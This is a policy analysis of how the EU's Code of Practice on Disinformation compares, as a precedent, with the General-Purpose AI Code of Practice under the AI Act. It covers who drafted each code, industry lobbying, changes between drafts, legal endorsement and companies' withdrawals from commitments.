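# The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as a precedent for its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

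## The two codes and why they are compared

The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation (the Disinformation Code) is a set of voluntary commitments by online platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and other organisations to limit the spread of false and misleading content. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) is a newer voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". Providers that sign the GPAI Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

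The GPAI Code's drafters named the Disinformation Code as an influence. Commentators have cited it as a model for AI or as a warning, often only in a sentence or footnote, and they disagree about whether it is the right precedent.

### What each code contains

Platforms, other technology companies and the advertising industry agreed on the first Disinformation Code in 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says this was the first time the industry had agreed on its own standards for fighting disinformation. The Commission then assessed how the code had worked and issued guidance in May 2021 on fixing its shortcomings. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented a strengthened code with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The commitments include keeping advertising revenue from those who spread disinformation, labelling political advertisements and disclosing their sponsors,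 acting against fake accounts and malicious deepfakes, giving researchers access to data, and making more use of fact-checkers' work. Each signatory chooses which commitments to take on and reports on how it carries them out.

On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The change in legal status took effect on 1 July 2025, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025). Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025) lists four companies with very large platforms or search engines as signatories at the start of 2025: Google, Meta,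 Microsoft and TikTok. Twitter, now X, had left in May 2023.

A statute, the AI Act, backed the GPAI Code from the beginning. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025), the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its provisions were then due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect sooner, on 2 August 2025. Verdict reported when the code appeared that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, would start enforcing those rules one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

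Those rules come in two tiers. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act defines these duties only broadly. According to interface's policy brief *The GPAI Code of Practice*, very specific rules for a fast-moving technology become obsolete before anyone can implement them, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. A code is one way around this problem, because its drafters can revise it more easily than a statute.

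The Commission published the final GPAI Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter sets out practical measures for providers' copyright policies. The safety and security chapter, which concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, describes practices for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Google and Microsoft have joined both this code and the Code of Practice on Disinformation, while Meta has signed only the disinformation code.

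### Self-regulation and co-regulation

In this comparison, self-regulation means rules that an industry writes for itself, with no legal consequence for breaking them. Co-regulation means rules that private parties write or help write, and that a public authority endorses and ties to legal duties. Others use the terms more loosely. A 2002 Commission document, quoted in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), counted as self-regulation almost any common rule or voluntary agreement among economic actors, NGOs and organised groups. By contrast, the lawyers Padova and Thess (2024), in *The AIA Code of Practice*, call a code co-regulatory whenever the regulated companies help to design the rules, which would cover even the Disinformation Code of 2018.

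On the narrower definitions, the stages of the two codes fall out as follows.

| Stage | Tie to the law | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation Code, 2018 | None | Self-regulation |
| Disinformation Code, 2022 | None yet; signatories revised it with recognition under the DSA in view | Disputed |
| Disinformation Code, from 1 July 2025 | Code of conduct under the DSA | Co-regulation |
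| GPAI Code in draft, 2024–2025 | The AI Act provides for it, but a draft has no effect | Co-regulation in preparation |
| GPAI Code, from August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found it adequate for showing compliance | Co-regulation |

The 2022 code is hard to classify as either self-regulation or co-regulation. Mündges and Park (2024) still call it self-regulatory in *But did they really?*, a study of platforms' reporting. Oleart and Bouza García, in *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation*, consider it the best illustration of a turn to co-regulation, in which the EU regulates together with platforms after previously leaving them to set their own policies. The Commission's role looks like co-regulation, since it wrote the guidance that the revision followed and chairs the code's permanent task-force. But the Commission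 also stated that it did not endorse the code, finding only that the text as a whole met its expectations. If co-regulation requires a legal tie, the code became co-regulatory in 2025.

Recognition under the DSA did not make the code compulsory. The think tank interface describes DSA codes as formally voluntary but part of a framework of binding duties, where they can have legal consequences in practice. It adds that the boundary between cooperation and enforceable obligation remains unclear. The GPAI Code has a similar status under the AI Act.

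### How codes came into the AI Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council, where national governments sit, adopted a position that covered general-purpose systems. In mid-2023 the European Parliament proposed further-reaching obligations for what it called foundation models, but neither it nor the Council asked for codes of practice.

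By mid-November 2023, the negotiators were moving towards a tiered scheme, with basic transparency duties for all models and heavier duties for the most powerful or most widely used. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper opposing it. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) that the codes would start without sanctions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies and thought it could jeopardise the whole Act.

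Critics responded within days. Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (Open Future, 2023) called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron and pointed to a decade of regulating social networks only after harm had appeared. A piece on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their principles, or punish them if they did not. Neither argument relies explicitly on the Disinformation Code. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, does cite the code. It argued that companies can ignore a voluntary code, and offered as proof that the Commission had been "predictably powerless" to stop X from leaving the Disinformation Code.

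The Commission had described X's departure differently when it happened six months earlier. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote, "You can run but you can't hide," in a message that DW quoted. He meant that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation for large platforms under the DSA that August, whether or not they had signed the code. X's departure therefore supports the institute's case against a code without legal backing, which is roughly what the three governments wanted, but it is weaker evidence about a code that accompanies binding duties.

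The legislators settled on the second arrangement. The Commission proposed a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and the negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. Codes of practice entered the Act during these closed talks. No public record shows who proposed them, but they probably came from the joint paper. The Act gave providers binding obligations and made the code a way to show that they meet them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early commentary on the deal, already considered codes of conduct and the DSA together when discussing the new rules. The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but in the DSA it refers to the effects of very large platforms on society and in the AI Act to the dangers of the most capable models.

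### Which earlier code is the precedent?

Thirteen independent experts led the writing of the GPAI Code as chairs and vice-chairs of its working groups. Their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) mentions the Disinformation Code once, in brackets, as an example of the EU codes that had informed them. The same sentence also lists research on how to govern AI, approaches from outside the EU and the working groups' own expertise. The experts gave the AI Act as their principal guide. They named no other EU code and did not specify what they had taken from the Disinformation Code.

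In *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* (2024), Jimmy Farrell and Afek Shamir of the think tank Pour Demain were more specific about what could carry over. They expected the GPAI Code to combine objectives, measures and performance indicators in a way similar, though not identical, to the Disinformation Code. They also speculated that signatories and oversight bodies might form a permanent task-force to keep the text current. Signatories of the GPAI Code have since set up a task-force chaired by the AI Office, much as the Commission chairs the older one. Farrell and Shamir saw X's exit as a "parallel case" too, but unlike the Future of Life Institute, they took it to show that a company outside the code must prove its compliance by other means, possibly at greater cost. They wrote as though the DSA had already incorporated the Disinformation Code, which happened only in 2025.

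*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisations RAND and interface, draws on the Disinformation Code more narrowly. It proposes a body of independent researchers to set standards for testing AI models, and cites as a precedent Commitment 27 of the 2022 Disinformation Code, under which signatories agree to fund and cooperate with an independent body that vets researchers seeking access to platform data. The two bodies are alike in their independence, but their work would be quite different, because the AI taskforce would also audit the methods and results of companies' own evaluations.

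Padova and Thess make the most favourable case for the Disinformation Code as a whole. They wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, in August 2024, before drafting of the AI code began. They called the EU's experience with codes "ambivalent". They cited the Disinformation Code as a success, based on a 2020 study for the Commission which concluded that it had produced positive results. Their example of failure was the codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Six years after the GDPR took effect, they counted two approved cross-border codes and six national ones, and they cited legal scholars who blamed the small number on the cost and a "tortuous" approval process.

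The paper's evidence covers only the 2018 version of the Disinformation Code, whose shortcomings the Commission set out to fix in 2021. Its purpose also shapes the comparison, since it recommends a quick procedure in which providers have more influence than other participants. The paper does not treat the two codes as equivalent. A footnote observes that the Commission had relied on a university professor as a "broker" for the Disinformation Code, whereas the AI Act regulates how the AI code is drawn up. IPWatchdog reported that on publication day the association, CCIA, complained that the final GPAI Code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers.

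*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a March 2025 article from the AI-Regulation Chair, a research group in Grenoble, calls the GDPR codes that Padova and Thess cite as a warning "perhaps the closest precedent" for the GPAI Code. Both kinds of code give companies a formal way to demonstrate that they comply with a statute. The GDPR and the AI Act also both let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, a power that nobody had yet used under the GDPR. The article treats the Disinformation Code differently, as a stage in the EU's gradual acceptance of such instruments. The 2018 version drew criticism for having no enforcement mechanism, and the 2022 version showed that a code could be strengthened. The article also acknowledges that independent national authorities enforce the GDPR, while the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. Since the article appeared,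 the Disinformation Code has gained its own formal place under a statute, which brings it closer to the GDPR codes.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright and was responsible for the copyright rules, doubts that any earlier code is an exact precedent. Peukert calls the AI Act's codes "a novel type of co-regulation". In Peukert's analysis, their legal effect resembles that of codes under the GDPR and the DSA, two laws that seem to have shaped the wording of the AI Act's article on codes, but both the effect and the drafting process are still markedly different. Peukert was also among the chairs who signed the November 2024 statement that mentions the Disinformation Code. That is compatible with these doubts, since drafters can learn from a code that has a different legal form. By contrast, *The European Constitutional Way to Address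 Disinformation* treats the DSA, the strengthened Disinformation Code and the AI Act as expressions of a single European model that combines procedural safeguards, risk regulation and co-regulation.

These writers often compare different things. Padova and Thess care most about who drafts the code and how much say the regulated companies have. The Grenoble article examines what a company gains under the statute by following the code, and what a public authority's approval adds. The Future of Life Institute treats companies' freedom to leave the code as the decisive point. The earlier code could be a sound precedent on one of these points but not on another.

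Verification, meaning who checks that signatories do what they promised, gets less attention in the debate over precedents, though it was half of the Verfassungsblog objection in 2023. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, takes its standard for this from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation. Under that standard, self- and co-regulation are legitimate only if they have targets, transparency, independent oversight, proportionality and effective redress. EU DisinfoLab's own complaint is about targets. If a platform reports that it stopped ten harmful incidents, the public learns very little without knowing whether to expect ten or a hundred.

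## Who writes the code

### The Disinformation Code: signatories as authors

Platforms and advertising businesses wrote the first Disinformation Code, which they would then have to follow. In January 2018 the Commission convened a High-Level Expert Group on fake news and online disinformation, and the code followed in October. According to Oleart and Bouza García, Meta was very active in the expert group and in private meetings with the Commission but stayed out of the public consultations.

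In its May 2021 guidance, the Commission left the drafting to the signatories but told them what to change. It asked them to bring in a wider range of participants, do more to cut off advertising revenue from disinformation, and use fact-checkers' work more consistently across countries and languages. It also asked for better data access for researchers, indicators for measuring results, and a permanent task-force to keep the code up to date.

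Fact-checkers and civil society groups then joined the revision of the disinformation code. The 2022 signatories included the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, alongside Google and Meta. Anyone who had helped write the text could also sign it.

A longer list of signatories does not show who wrote which commitment. Oleart and Bouza García, drawing on consultation responses, records of meetings and 45 interviews, call the platforms the "main drafters" and say they shaped the code "to their convenience". On this account, the largest companies kept control of the text even as the membership widened.

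### The GPAI Code: independent experts as authors

The AI Office organised the drafting of the GPAI Code from the start. On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act came into force, it called for participants and opened a consultation, which received 427 submissions. To take part, providers needed existing or planned business in the EU, civil society groups needed a presence there, and academics needed only relevant expertise. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

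The AI Office also chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who worked unpaid and could not have a financial interest in the outcome. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, reviewed the submissions and wrote every draft. Peukert, one of the chairs, knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument that outside experts drafted in this way. European standards bodies also appoint someone to prepare drafts, but that person must seek consensus, which the chairs did not have to do.

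The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants submitted 354 survey responses on the first and 336 on the second. The text changed considerably between drafts. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included key performance indicators, some with numerical targets. One measured the share of commitments for which a company's safety framework set out procedures, with a target of 100%. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs removed the indicators and told participants not to expect them back. Farrell and Shamir had expected the code to resemble the Disinformation Code in this respect. The chairs also dropped the Disinformation Code from their list of influences in that draft, without giving a reason. The final text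 appeared about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

The chairs worked with the AI Office, which wrote the consultation questions, published the drafts and gave legal advice. In a box it added to the second draft, the Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines. The Office itself also wrote the template for summarising training data, although the Act names that summary as a subject for the code. Every provider must complete the template, whether or not it signs the code.

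Civil society groups could comment on drafts of the GPAI code for ten months, but only providers could sign the finished version. Fact-checkers, by contrast, had signed the Disinformation Code in 2022. Reporters Without Borders, which had also signed that code, walked out of the GPAI process before it ended.

### The dispute over industry access

The European Commission announced in its call for participants that providers, as the "main addressees" of the code, would have their own workshops with the chairs. Before the first workshop, it promised that all plenary participants would receive high-level minutes.

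*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the anti-lobbying group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that participants never received those minutes. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. Everyone else had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

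Some participants did praise the process as inclusive, though they found its speed and the technical knowledge it demanded to be a barrier, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The sharpest allegation came near the end of the process, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official.

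The consultants who supported the AI Office drew criticism too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that one of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code, and that the largest technology companies were paying members of the think tank CEPS. Euronews (2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants handled meetings and summarised written comments. Summaries can affect what the drafters notice, even though writing them is not the same as drafting the code. A professor of public management whom the investigators consulted thought the ties were problematic but not automatically a conflict of interest.

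Padova and Thess, in their paper for CCIA, asked the AI Office to keep providers' input "clearly differentiated" from everyone else's and to give it more weight. They based this on the AI Act, under which the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while other stakeholders may "support the process". They also argued that a new AI Office would need the companies' technical knowledge.

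Peukert defends the workshops on similar grounds, arguing that only providers bear the duties the code covers, only they can sign it, and they know best how the technology works. Peukert adds that the chairs were free to meet any other stakeholder who asked. Peukert helped to run the process, but this defence of it has a firm basis in the Act. The Disinformation Code gave the regulated companies an even larger role, since they helped write it.

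### What changed between the drafts

Both sides accept that providers had better access. Whether it weakened the code is a separate matter, and the drafts allow a partial check.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic risks | Among risks "for potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess |
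| Datasets from third parties | "copyright due diligence" | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No measure |
| Models that reproduce protected works | "best efforts to prevent an overfitting" | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" of memorisation | "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" |
| Ban on infringing uses in the terms of use | Required | Required, except for open-source models | Required |
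| Summary of copyright policy | Signatories "commit to" publishing it | "encouraged" to publish it | "encouraged" to publish it |

The change on discrimination fits Corporate Europe Observatory's account closely. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for this risk to become optional, and in the third draft it did. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, the chairs' stated reason was that other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the GDPR and the DSA, would deal better with the risks they had made optional. CDT replied that those laws do not cover the risks to fundamental rights that arise from the models themselves. The drafts cannot show whether the chairs made the change because the companies asked for it.

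The rules on third-party datasets are better evidence of a retreat, because they became weaker in each round. Under the second draft, a company acquiring a dataset would have sought assurances that the supplier had respected copyright, checked whether they were plausible and, if they fell short, tested random samples. In the third draft's copyright section, Peukert and Castets-Renard asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the software that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, the file listing the parts of a website that automated crawlers should avoid. The final chapter has no equivalent rule. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* identifies the lack of safeguards on third-party data as a gap.

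Google and Microsoft had argued that the original measure would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. Padova and Thess would have objected on other grounds, since they wanted the code to avoid legal assessments of copyright compliance. A company can check a crawler's settings far more easily than the legal status of millions of works. That may justify replacing the sampling exercise with a simpler check, but it does not explain why the final text has no check.

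In its example, Corporate Europe Observatory wrongly says that a prohibition on infringing uses became "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. The second draft contained two separate measures, one on training the model not to reproduce protected works and the other on banning infringing uses in the company's terms. The third draft kept both, though it weakened the first and added an exception for open-source models to the second. The final chapter still requires the ban, as Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* confirms.

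The rule on output then became stricter in one respect. The third draft concerned systems that "repeatedly" generate infringing material, and the final text dropped that word. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that a chair had told the last plenary that "memorisation" was a technical term without a legal definition. The final measure instead requires safeguards against output that reproduces protected training material. This change came in the last months of drafting, when Nemitz and Oueslati say the leading companies had their most privileged access.

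Peukert also says that the chairs could, and did, adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected. The demotion of discrimination is consistent with this, because it stayed despite an open letter of protest from civil society groups. But it does not show that the chairs were equally free to overrule providers. Peukert acknowledges that the final text already reflected the "red lines of all key actors", since otherwise the companies would not have signed and the Commission would not have approved it within three weeks. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, and that the drafters therefore had to give them enough to get them to sign.

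So the companies lost the formal authorship they had under the Disinformation Code and kept much of the leverage that came with it, but that leverage had limits. Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, and CCIA still complained that the final version was burdensome.

### Who answers for the text

Peukert's main worry about the process is that no single actor controlled the drafting, signing and approval. The chairs proposed the text, the providers signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate. Nobody took a formal vote. Each group can say, with some justification, that another was responsible for a weak or unclear provision. Peukert considers the public bodies' approval the strongest source of the code's legitimacy.

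Outsiders will find it hard to reconstruct who insisted on what. The chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

Independent experts wrote the code, but responsibility for it may in practice fall to the Commission. The AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the code allows exemptions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), the Ombudswoman took up the case in February 2026. Her remit covers EU institutions, so the Commission has to answer for the code's wording.

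Responsibility for the text of the Disinformation Code is easier to assign, because its signatories negotiated the commitments they later accepted. The drawback is that the companies with the most to lose from strict commitments helped decide how strict to make them.

### Keeping the codes up to date

The Commission chairs the Disinformation Code's task-force and its AI Office chairs the AI code's, but the two differ in membership and tasks. All signatories of the Disinformation Code belong to its permanent task-force, including fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as platforms. Media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and a European network of disinformation researchers also take part. The task-force decides by consensus, and its tasks include adapting the commitments as technology and the law change.

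The GPAI Code's Signatory Taskforce has a narrower purpose, which the European Commission describes as helping signatories apply the code coherently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting covered how to forecast when models might reach dangerous capabilities and how to assess harmful manipulation. The answers could affect what the safety chapter requires in practice. Only providers can sign the code, so the groups that commented on the drafts have no seat on the taskforce as signatories. Formal revision is a separate process, with a review due at least every two years. Under the third draft, the AI Office could encourage updates, but signatories would still need to sign them.

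The AI Office has kept the chair-led method for its next AI Act code, on labelling AI-generated content. MLex's *GenAI developers see second iteration of EU code of practice* reports that independent experts appointed by the Commission also wrote the second draft of this code. Both this code and the Disinformation Code address deepfakes, but the platforms wrote only the earlier one.

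## What endorsement does, and what it costs to refuse, leave or sign in part

### Recognition under the Digital Services Act

Until July 2025, a company did not break the law merely by breaking its promises under the Disinformation Code. In October 2024, the signatories asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators sit, to assess the code under the DSA. Both gave favourable opinions in February 2025. According to disinfocode.eu's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the signatories asked for the code's new status under the DSA to start only on 1 July.

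Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they do not prescribe particular measures against disinformation. A code's recognised status matters because it helps to fill that gap. Taking part in such a code counts as a possible measure, and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges what a platform has done.

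Recognition also widened the independent audit that large platforms must undergo every year, which since July 2025 has covered their commitments under the code. Democracy Reporting International explains that after a negative finding, a platform has one month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report back to the Commission. It is uncertain how strict the audits will be, because each platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. In *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025), Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network says that this leaves platforms "wiggle room", and that nobody can measure the quality of the audits without guidance from the Commission.

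Under recital 104 of the DSA, joining a code and carrying it out does not in itself create a presumption that a platform complies with the Act.

### The adequacy assessment

The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the GPAI Code much sooner, publishing their adequacy assessments on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the code appeared and one day before the duties it covers took effect. Providers can therefore use the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 53 of the AI Act, which applies to all general-purpose models, and Article 55, which adds duties for models with systemic risk.

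Commentators disagreed about how far following the code proves compliance. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, published before the assessment, expected signatories to an adequate code to have a "presumption of conformity". Regulators would then have to treat a provider that followed the code as compliant unless they could show otherwise. In Peukert's reading of the Act, following the code is evidence of compliance but never conclusive, and the Commission still has to judge each case.

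The text of the Act supports Peukert. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the original wording alongside this year's amendments. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is published. The next sentence grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with such a standard. Article 55(2) draws the same distinction for models with systemic risk. The distinction would serve no purpose if codes had the same effect as standards.

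Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not create rules, but this one matches the articles it explains.

### General validity and its removal

The original 2024 text of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provided for a second, more formal kind of endorsement. The Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states, and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act did not define general validity or make clear whether providers could rely on a code without this approval.

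*The AI Act's GPAI Code* considered two meanings of "general validity". It might only have determined where in the EU a code applied, as under the GDPR. Or it might have worked like a mechanism in German labour law, by which the state extends a collective agreement to every employer in a sector, including those that never signed it. The article preferred the second meaning because it would stop companies from gaining an advantage by staying out. Under Peukert's similarly far-reaching interpretation, the code would have become the only set of rules by which any provider could demonstrate compliance.

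The Commission never used the power, and the AI Omnibus abolished it. The legislators reasoned that codes with such limited effect did not need formal approval, and they confirmed that providers can rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. The AI Office and the AI Board previously assessed codes together, but under the amended *Article 56* the Commission decides alone, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

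The change weakens the comparison with the GDPR codes, since the power to grant general validity was one feature the two shared. The Commission can also no longer extend a successful code to companies that refuse it. Under the Act, it can still impose common rules on all providers, but only if no code was ready in time or the existing one is inadequate.

### Twitter's exit and whether the codes are voluntary

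Twitter left the Disinformation Code in May 2023, when the code still had no legal effect. A signatory leaves by notifying the task-force, and the code continues for everyone else. Hendrix (2023), in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, reported that Breton appeared to confirm the departure on 26 May, a day after rumours of it spread. In the message quoted earlier, he promised that the Commission's teams would be "ready for enforcement" once the DSA applied to large platforms that August.

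Other politicians went further. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that Twitter would be banned from the EU if it repeatedly broke the rules, according to The Next Web. On 5 June Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, said that Twitter had "chosen confrontation". She acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that the company's compliance with EU law would be "scrutinised vigorously and urgently", Pitchers reported in *Twitter has chosen 'confrontation' with Brussels over disinformation code of conduct*. The immediate practical loss was small. Twitter would not take part in a new voluntary scheme for labelling AI-generated content that the Commission was adding to the code.

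A week later, in *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the legal scholars Vander Maelen and Griffin asked whether codes under the DSA are really voluntary. The statute repeatedly describes them as voluntary, but under recital 104 the Commission may count it against a large platform that it refused an invitation to join a code without a proper explanation. A negative audit of a platform's commitments can also count against it. A platform that has infringed the DSA can offer to join a code as part of its plan to remedy the infringement. Because the duties in Articles 34 and 35 are so vague, the Commission has wide discretion to decide who has breached them, and Vander Maelen and Griffin took Jourová's warning as a sign that it would use this discretion to make companies follow codes.

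They saw advantages in this because critics had called the earlier self-regulatory codes toothless. But they also worried that the Commission could threaten DSA proceedings to press companies into "voluntarily" suppressing lawful but controversial content. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, later called participation "all but inescapable" for the largest platforms.

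Breton and Jourová both replied, in substance, that the binding duties come from the DSA and apply to a platform whether or not it signs. By leaving, Twitter gave up one way of meeting those duties but took on no new duties. Mündges told Jahangir, as an example, that if Meta replaced fact-checkers in Europe with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts, it would have to show that the notes work.

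This is correct as a statement of the law, but it does not fully answer Vander Maelen and Griffin, because the Commission decides whether a substitute is good enough, and in 2021 it told the signatories what it wanted in the code. A cautious company might well join to avoid arguing with the Commission over a substitute. But the large platforms' actions in early 2025 suggest that "inescapable" was too strong.

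### The commitments companies dropped in early 2025

Before recognition, each signatory could revise the list of measures it had agreed to carry out. The Commission published the large platforms' new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 lists and found that the platforms had signed up to 31% fewer measures. The average service had signed up to about 77 of the 132 available measures in 2022 and about 53 in 2025. The table adds up the organisation's counts for each company's services, so a measure that a company accepted for three services counts three times.

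| Company | Services | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |

Support for fact-checkers fell the most, by 64%. Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing dropped every fact-checking measure. Google, Microsoft and TikTok also dropped all the measures on political advertising, saying they do not allow it. Democracy Reporting International objected that a ban needs enforcing and that political actors had got around TikTok's during the Romanian elections. All four companies dropped Commitment 27, which concerns an independent body to vet researchers. Paskov and colleagues had cited it as a precedent for AI only weeks earlier.

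The code allows a signatory to drop measures that are no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable", provided that it explains why. Google largely repeated that wording when it explained why it was leaving the fact-checking measures. LinkedIn argued that the measures were disproportionate to its risks, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Yet in its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk from election misinformation as high and listed work with external fact-checkers among its safeguards.

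Some of the remaining commitments were conditional. TikTok would keep certain fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same. Meta kept most of its fact-checking commitments but reserved the right to reconsider them. It had announced on 7 January that it would end its fact-checking programmes in the United States. If Meta withdrew, TikTok could drop those measures without breaching its commitments.

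The approaching audits were probably one cause of the cuts. Democracy Reporting International links the companies' review of their promises to the code's new legal force. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from measures on media literacy and safe design, and considered their terms too vague. Democracy Reporting International disagreed, because the code attaches reporting requirements to each commitment and is therefore more specific than the DSA's general duties. But Meta's announcement shows that the political climate was changing too, and the two causes cannot be separated using the lists alone.

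The Commission and the Board endorsed the code despite the reductions, three weeks after the revised lists appeared. The preamble made those lists the basis for the official assessment. The code's text had hardly changed since 2022, but the largest companies had promised to carry out much less of it. They still have to deal with the same risks under the DSA, and Democracy Reporting International expects them to show that their alternatives are at least as effective.

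AI model providers had no comparable chance to reduce their commitments between signing and endorsement. They knew before they signed what legal effect the GPAI Code was meant to have, and they bargained over the drafts.

### Refusing the GPAI Code or signing one chapter

Companies can also sign the GPAI Code in part, but they must accept or leave out whole chapters, not individual measures. *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the Commission's confirmation a week after the code appeared. A company that leaves out a chapter cannot use the code to show that it complies with the duties that chapter covers.

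xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, must therefore demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, since it signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act explicitly provides for something close to the opposite case, in which a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limits itself to the general duties. The Commission nevertheless accepted xAI's choice.

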